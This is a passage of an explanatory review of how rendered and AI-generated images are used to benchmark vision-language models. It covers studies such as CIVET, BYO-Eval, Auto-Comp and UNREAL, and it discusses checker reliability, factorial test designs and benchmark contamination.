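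The correlations are less impressive beside others that Perrault and colleagues report. On rendered images alone, models' scores on two different skills, judging a scene and measuring, had a rank correlation of 0.61. A correlation of 0.63 between two versions of one question is hardly higher, so it may partly reflect a general difference between strong and weak models. However, scores for reading text and for judging a scene had a correlation of only 0.23, so models that are good at one skill are not always good at others. Small sets of real photographs also make the rankings noisy, which lowers the correlation that even a perfect synthetic test could reach.

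The evidence covers only three of the benchmark's 24 factual questions. The synthetic and real images match only approximately, since the rendered tape measures stand under solar panels while the real ones stand against monitors, tables and a fence. One researcher labelled all the photographs of cars.

Arnould, Khazem and Ali Mehenni (2025), in *BYO-Eval*, correlated individual answers instead of rankings. They rendered chess and poker scenes, asked models to count, identify and locate the pieces or cards, and compared the answers with those for real images. On a sample of 80 images, the correlation was above 0.9 for six of the eight models. This is weaker evidence than it appears, at least for counting. If the number of chess pieces varies from one to 20, a model that counts roughly right will give high numbers for crowded boards and low ones for sparse boards, whether the images are rendered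 or real. Its answers on the two kinds of image will be strongly correlated even if its mistakes on them are unrelated.

A developer choosing a model can use the correlations of Perrault and colleagues to estimate roughly how often the two tests will agree. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.63 means that two models picked at random will be in the same order on both tests about 72% of the time, and 0.79 means about 80%. The pairs that change places mostly have similar scores, so a rendered test is most likely to mislead when the models are close competitors.

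## Can test images be both realistic and controlled?

A rendered test would mislead less often if its images looked like photographs and its maker still controlled everything in them. Several groups have tried to build such a test, but in general, the more realistic their images are, the less certain the tester can be of what they show.

### Real objects on a plain grid

*CIVET* (Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues, 2025) divides a plain square image into a 9 by 9 grid and starts with flat shapes. Four shapes, six colours and three kinds of sheen make 72 objects, and placing each object in each of the 81 cells in turn gives 5,832 images. Every combination appears exactly once, whereas CLEVR's random scenes are balanced only on average.

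To make the images more like photographs, they took a zebra, a giraffe and an elephant from COCO photographs and placed each animal in every cell, producing 243 images. They used CLIP to find clear examples and chose one picture of each animal by hand. A program places the animal, so the correct answer is certain.

| Model | Names the animal | Says where the animal is | Says where a flat shape is |
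|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 91% | 37% | 42% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 80% | 51% | 47% |
| Molmo 7B | 70% | 53% | 62% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 97% | 52% | 61% |
| CLIP | 67% | 15% | 14% |
| Guessing | 33% | 11% | 11% |

Real animals were about as hard to locate as flat shapes, so the shapes' unfamiliar look probably does not explain the low scores. But the test used only three animals on an empty background, so it cannot show how the models would perform on a crowded scene.

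Filling every cell also showed that accuracy depends on position. LLaVA-NeXT 13B recognised 83% and 90% of shapes in the two top corners, and 100% in almost every cell near the bottom. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a test made of photographs could easily miss this.

The words used to describe an image can be ambiguous even when researchers control everything in it. When people had to say where a yellow star was, they matched the official answers only 73% of the time, although they still beat every model. They tended to call only the middle column "center", while in the official answers the word covered three columns. Some of the models' errors may also be disagreements about what "center" means.

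### Rendered scenes that change in small steps

With the chess and poker scenes of Arnould and colleagues, a tester can change one property, such as the number of pieces or the amount of blur, while everything else stays the same. The tester lists in a file which properties should vary and which should stay fixed, and Blender renders every combination. The program saves a record of each scene and reads the correct answer from it, as CLEVR's generator does.

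Plotting a model's errors against each step shows where it starts to fail. GPT-4.1 counted up to five chess pieces perfectly, was wrong by about one piece on average up to 15, and made larger mistakes beyond that. It nearly always undercounted poker cards. When asked to locate a piece on a four-by-four board, Llama 4 Scout repeatedly named rows and columns that did not exist, probably because it assumed a standard eight-by-eight board.

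Arnould and colleagues also rebuilt 80 of the rendered chess scenes with real pieces, following the saved records. Each rebuilt scene therefore matches a rendered one, whereas Common-O's rendered and photographed scenes were not matched pairs.

### Crossing objects, positions and backgrounds

Super-CLEVR varied its factors separately, which shows how much each one reduces performance but not whether one makes another's effect worse. A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen factors, so it can show both.

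Suppose a tester asks models to name the object on a counter. The object is a mug, a shoe or a lamp. It stands on the left, in the centre or on the right, and the background is either plain white or a kitchen. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 kinds of picture. With ten renderings of each, from slightly different camera angles, the test has 180 images. Here are invented results, with 30 images behind each of the percentages in the first three rows:

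| Position | Plain | Kitchen | Cost of the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Centre | 100% | 90% | 10 points |
| Right | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| All | 93% | 70% | 23 points |

Comparing the 90 plain pictures with the 90 kitchen pictures isolates the effect of clutter, because the objects and positions are the same in both. Comparing the 60 pictures for each position isolates the effect of position. Accuracy is 85% on the left, 95% in the centre and 65% on the right. The last column shows that the two effects interact, since clutter lowers accuracy most on the right. With so few images, the 10-point drops on the left and in the centre could easily be chance, but the 50-point drop on the right could not. The tester could then look at what stands on the right, perhaps a stove, and render the scene again without it.

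The tester can also compare accuracy on the objects, with 60 pictures of each, and then on each combination of object and background. If the kitchen background lowers accuracy on the shoe but not on the mug, the model is probably using the background to guess. Photographs rarely allow this comparison, because most photographed mugs are in kitchens and most photographed shoes are not.

The main cost is size. Adding four levels of lighting to this design would raise the number of images from 180 to 720.

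### Images drawn from a description

An image generator can produce a realistic kitchen from a sentence, whereas rendering one requires somebody to model everything in it. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) starts with "concepts", such as a monitor to the left of a bicycle, which a program assembles from lists of 250 objects, 20 colours and four spatial relations. Each concept gets two captions. The minimal caption names the objects and adds "on a white background". For the contextual caption, the language model Gemma 3 writes a natural sentence that puts the same objects in a realistic setting, such as a photography studio. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 then produces an image from each caption.

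The concept gives the correct answer only if the generator has drawn it faithfully, so each picture has to pass several checks:

1. An object detector confirms that the picture contains the right objects in the right numbers.
2. For minimal pictures, a program confirms that everything around the objects is close to white.
3. Gemma 3, which can also read images, answers questions such as "What color is the monitor?", and its answers must match the concept.

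Most pictures failed. For 100,000 concepts with two coloured objects, 26,388 plain pictures and 36,200 cluttered ones passed. With three coloured objects, only about 3,000 of each passed.

#### Plain and cluttered versions of the same concept

Both versions passed for 39,234 concepts, so Sbrolli and colleagues could compare the two versions. The models had to pick the caption that fitted the picture. In the swap test, the wrong captions exchange the colours or the objects, so "a red cube and a blue sphere" becomes "a blue cube and a red sphere". The confusion test adds captions with repetitions, such as "a red cube and a red sphere". The table shows the scores on concepts with two objects for the largest model they tested from SigLIP 2, a newer family of models similar to CLIP.

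| Test | Guessing | Plain | Cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, swap | 50% | 72.1% | 69.0% |
| Colour, confusion | 6.3% | 52.3% | 41.8% |
| Position, swap | 50% | 61.4% | 75.2% |
| Position, confusion | 25% | 61.2% | 72.4% |

In images with two objects, clutter lowered all 20 models' scores on the colour confusion test and raised them all by 5 to 17 points on the position swap test. Sbrolli and colleagues conclude that realistic surroundings help models judge position but distract them from colours, almost without exception. This conclusion is too strong for the colour swap test, where eight of the 20 models did slightly better with clutter.

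The cause is also uncertain, because the caption changed along with the picture. The models may have judged position more accurately because the sentence was more natural, whatever the picture looked like. A factorial design would separate the effects of caption and picture. A minimal caption without the words "on a white background" fits both pictures, so testers could use the same sentence for each.

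#### Editing a picture until the answer changes

*Genesis* (2026) introduces UNREAL, a benchmark of 600 questions about science, mathematics, logic and perception, set in photorealistic scenes. The questions are meant to be answered from the picture, even where it contradicts what a textbook would lead a model to expect.

UNREAL starts from an existing question and picture. One model sorts the picture's properties into those the answer depends on, which must stay fixed, and those that can vary, such as lighting or background. An image generator then edits the scene in a way that changes the answer, for example by adding or removing an object. Because the edit may go wrong, two AI checkers read the new answer from the finished picture, and the pipeline keeps the picture only if they agree. People then check every question. Auto-Comp rejects a picture that does not match the plan, whereas UNREAL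 takes its answer from what the picture shows.

GPT-5.5 scored highest, at 59.6%, followed by Qwen3.6-Plus at 42.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 37.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 32.9%, and Qwen3-VL-32B, an openly available model, scored 24.3%. The paper describes mathematics as the hardest subject for all the models, but GPT-5.5 scored 62.9% on it, as high as on any other subject.

It is hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from the unexpected scenes, because the main results include no human score and no scores on the unedited pictures, which would be the natural baseline. The two best models come from the companies whose models generated and checked the pictures, though this may be a coincidence, since both are strong models.

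### Wrong pictures and unreliable checkers

Discarding bad pictures biases a test towards scenes that the generator draws well. Stable Diffusion drew "over" much more successfully than "under", and pictures with magenta or olive objects often failed the checks. In a factorial design, discarding the failures would leave some cells nearly empty, often those for the unusual combinations that the tester most wanted.

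The finished test also depends more on the checker when the generator fails often. In a hypothetical case where only 3,000 of 100,000 pictures are right, a checker that accepts all of those and 1% of the wrong ones would let in 970 wrong pictures, about a quarter of the test. Auto-Comp's checks must have worked better than this, because people scored 94–97% on its questions about three coloured objects.

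A checker may also misread pictures in the same way as the models under test. Gemma 3 wrote Auto-Comp's contextual captions, checked the colours, and was then tested on the benchmark. Pictures that Gemma misread would usually have failed the check, so the test may leave out some of the pictures it gets wrong. There is little sign that this raised Gemma's score, since it got 88.3% on the plain version of the two-colour swap test, below Qwen2.5-VL (89.9%) and InternVL3 (90.3%).

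Agreement between automatic checkers and people varies. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), a test of image generators, the automatic verdict matched the human one on 348 of 365 questions (95.3%). In *NegT2IBench* (2026), which tests whether generators can follow instructions about what to leave out, the best of eight AI judges agreed with people at a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *UniGenBench++* (2025) sorted 168 disagreements between an automatic judge and people, and 53% concerned composition or relations between objects. This is some evidence that the judges are weak at what Auto-Comp tests, although such questions may have been the most common. *GenPuzzle* (2026) recommends that people still review ambiguous cases in a puzzle benchmark.

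Using several checkers helps less than it might seem. In *GenOlympiad*, any two of the three AI judges agreed with each other more than 96% of the time. If each judge were wrong on 4.7% of the questions and their mistakes were independent, two of them would agree only about

0.953² + 0.047² ≈ 91%

of the time. So they probably make many of the same mistakes, unless the people were wrong in those cases. UNREAL's two checkers both come from the Qwen family, so their agreement is weak evidence without the human check that follows.

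### Generated pictures are too regular

Even a correct generated picture can differ from a photograph in ways that affect scores. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures from 13 generators, then tested each classifier on new pictures from the same generator and on real photographs.

| Source of the training pictures | Accuracy on new pictures from the same source | Accuracy on real photographs |
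|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| Flux-dev | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen | 97.9% | 9.9% |

The classifier trained on Qwen's pictures recognised the generator's version of each object almost perfectly but was nearly useless on real photographs. The paper concludes that generated pictures probably make the categories easier to tell apart than they are in reality. Newer generators were often worse than Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest in this table.

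This need not conflict with *BLEnD-Vis*, where a newer generator's pictures gave almost the same scores as real ones. *BLEnD-Vis* tested whether already trained models could understand each picture, while the classifiers depended on variety across thousands of pictures, which can be too similar even when each one is convincing.

### Control of the test without control of the training

CoGenT could withhold purple cubes from training because its designers chose both the training and test images. Someone testing a pretrained vision-language model chooses only the test images. Auto-Comp could generate an olive kettle under a magenta lamp, but nobody could be sure that a commercial model had not already seen that combination in training, since it may have learned from billions of images.

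When the training data are public, researchers can check whether a combination is new. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, did this for CLIP models trained on several known collections. They looked for test photographs whose objects had each appeared in the training data but never all together. In the task of finding the photograph that fits a caption, 17–44% of the test examples met this condition, and the share generally fell as the training collection grew.

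The models did about as well on these new combinations as on familiar ones. Wiedemer and colleagues could predict the accuracy from how often each object had appeared on its own, using the geometric mean. For one object seen a million times and another seen 100 times, this is

√(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000,

while the ordinary average would be about 500,000. A rare object therefore holds back the whole combination, however common its partner is.

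This result is encouraging, but it involves a fairly easy kind of novelty. A model can find a photograph of a dog and an umbrella by looking for each of them, without working out how they are related. In COVR, VisualBERT handled new pairs of names well but failed on new arrangements of reasoning steps. Some of the combinations Wiedemer and colleagues tested may not be entirely new, because they counted an object as present in a training image only if the caption mentioned it.

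Researchers can also train the model themselves on data they have chosen. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) did so and found only a weak ability to handle new combinations, and this ability depended on what else was in the training data. Training the model gives researchers back the control they had with CLEVR, but it shows what a certain kind of model can learn and cannot be used to test a finished commercial model.

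### Fresh images when old tests leak

Public benchmarks can end up in training data, which raises scores without improving the skill being tested. *FineVision* (2025) found that 2.15–3.05% of the images in three widely used open training collections also appear in common benchmarks. Models trained without those images scored about 2.7–3.7 points lower. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) found that at least 6.6% of MathVista questions use images from the training sets of academic datasets. Leakage is also hard to detect afterwards. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports that some of the usual detection methods failed under proper controls.

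Testers can use image generators to make new test images. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations* to catch models that had memorised a test. For example, if the original photograph shows a speed limit of 35, an image generator redraws the scene with a sign for 45 and keeps the rest of the layout. A model that has memorised the answer "35" should then fail.

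Two models were deliberately trained on the test questions to see whether the method would detect this. The table shows the models' results on MMStar, a general benchmark, after three passes of training on the questions.

| Model | Original pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, not trained on the test | 62.0% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, trained on the test | 99.0% | 56.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, not trained on the test | 37.8% | 69.3% |
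| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained on the test | 50.7% | 37.0% |

Every model trained on the test did worse on the altered pictures, while those not trained on it did much better. So the method detects this sort of leakage well, at least when the training is as heavy as it was here. But the altered pictures were clearly easier, by 31 points for LLaVA. The language model that described each new scene was given the new answer, so the pictures may show it unusually plainly. Park and colleagues also kept only questions with an unambiguous answer, which left 478 of MMStar's 1,500. A model's score on the altered pictures therefore does not show what it would have scored on the original test without leakage.

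Newly generated images prevent a model from scoring well by memorising a test's questions, but the model can still gain an advantage from training on the same kind of image. Once the generating program is public, developers can train models on its output, as researchers have already done with images of coloured shapes.
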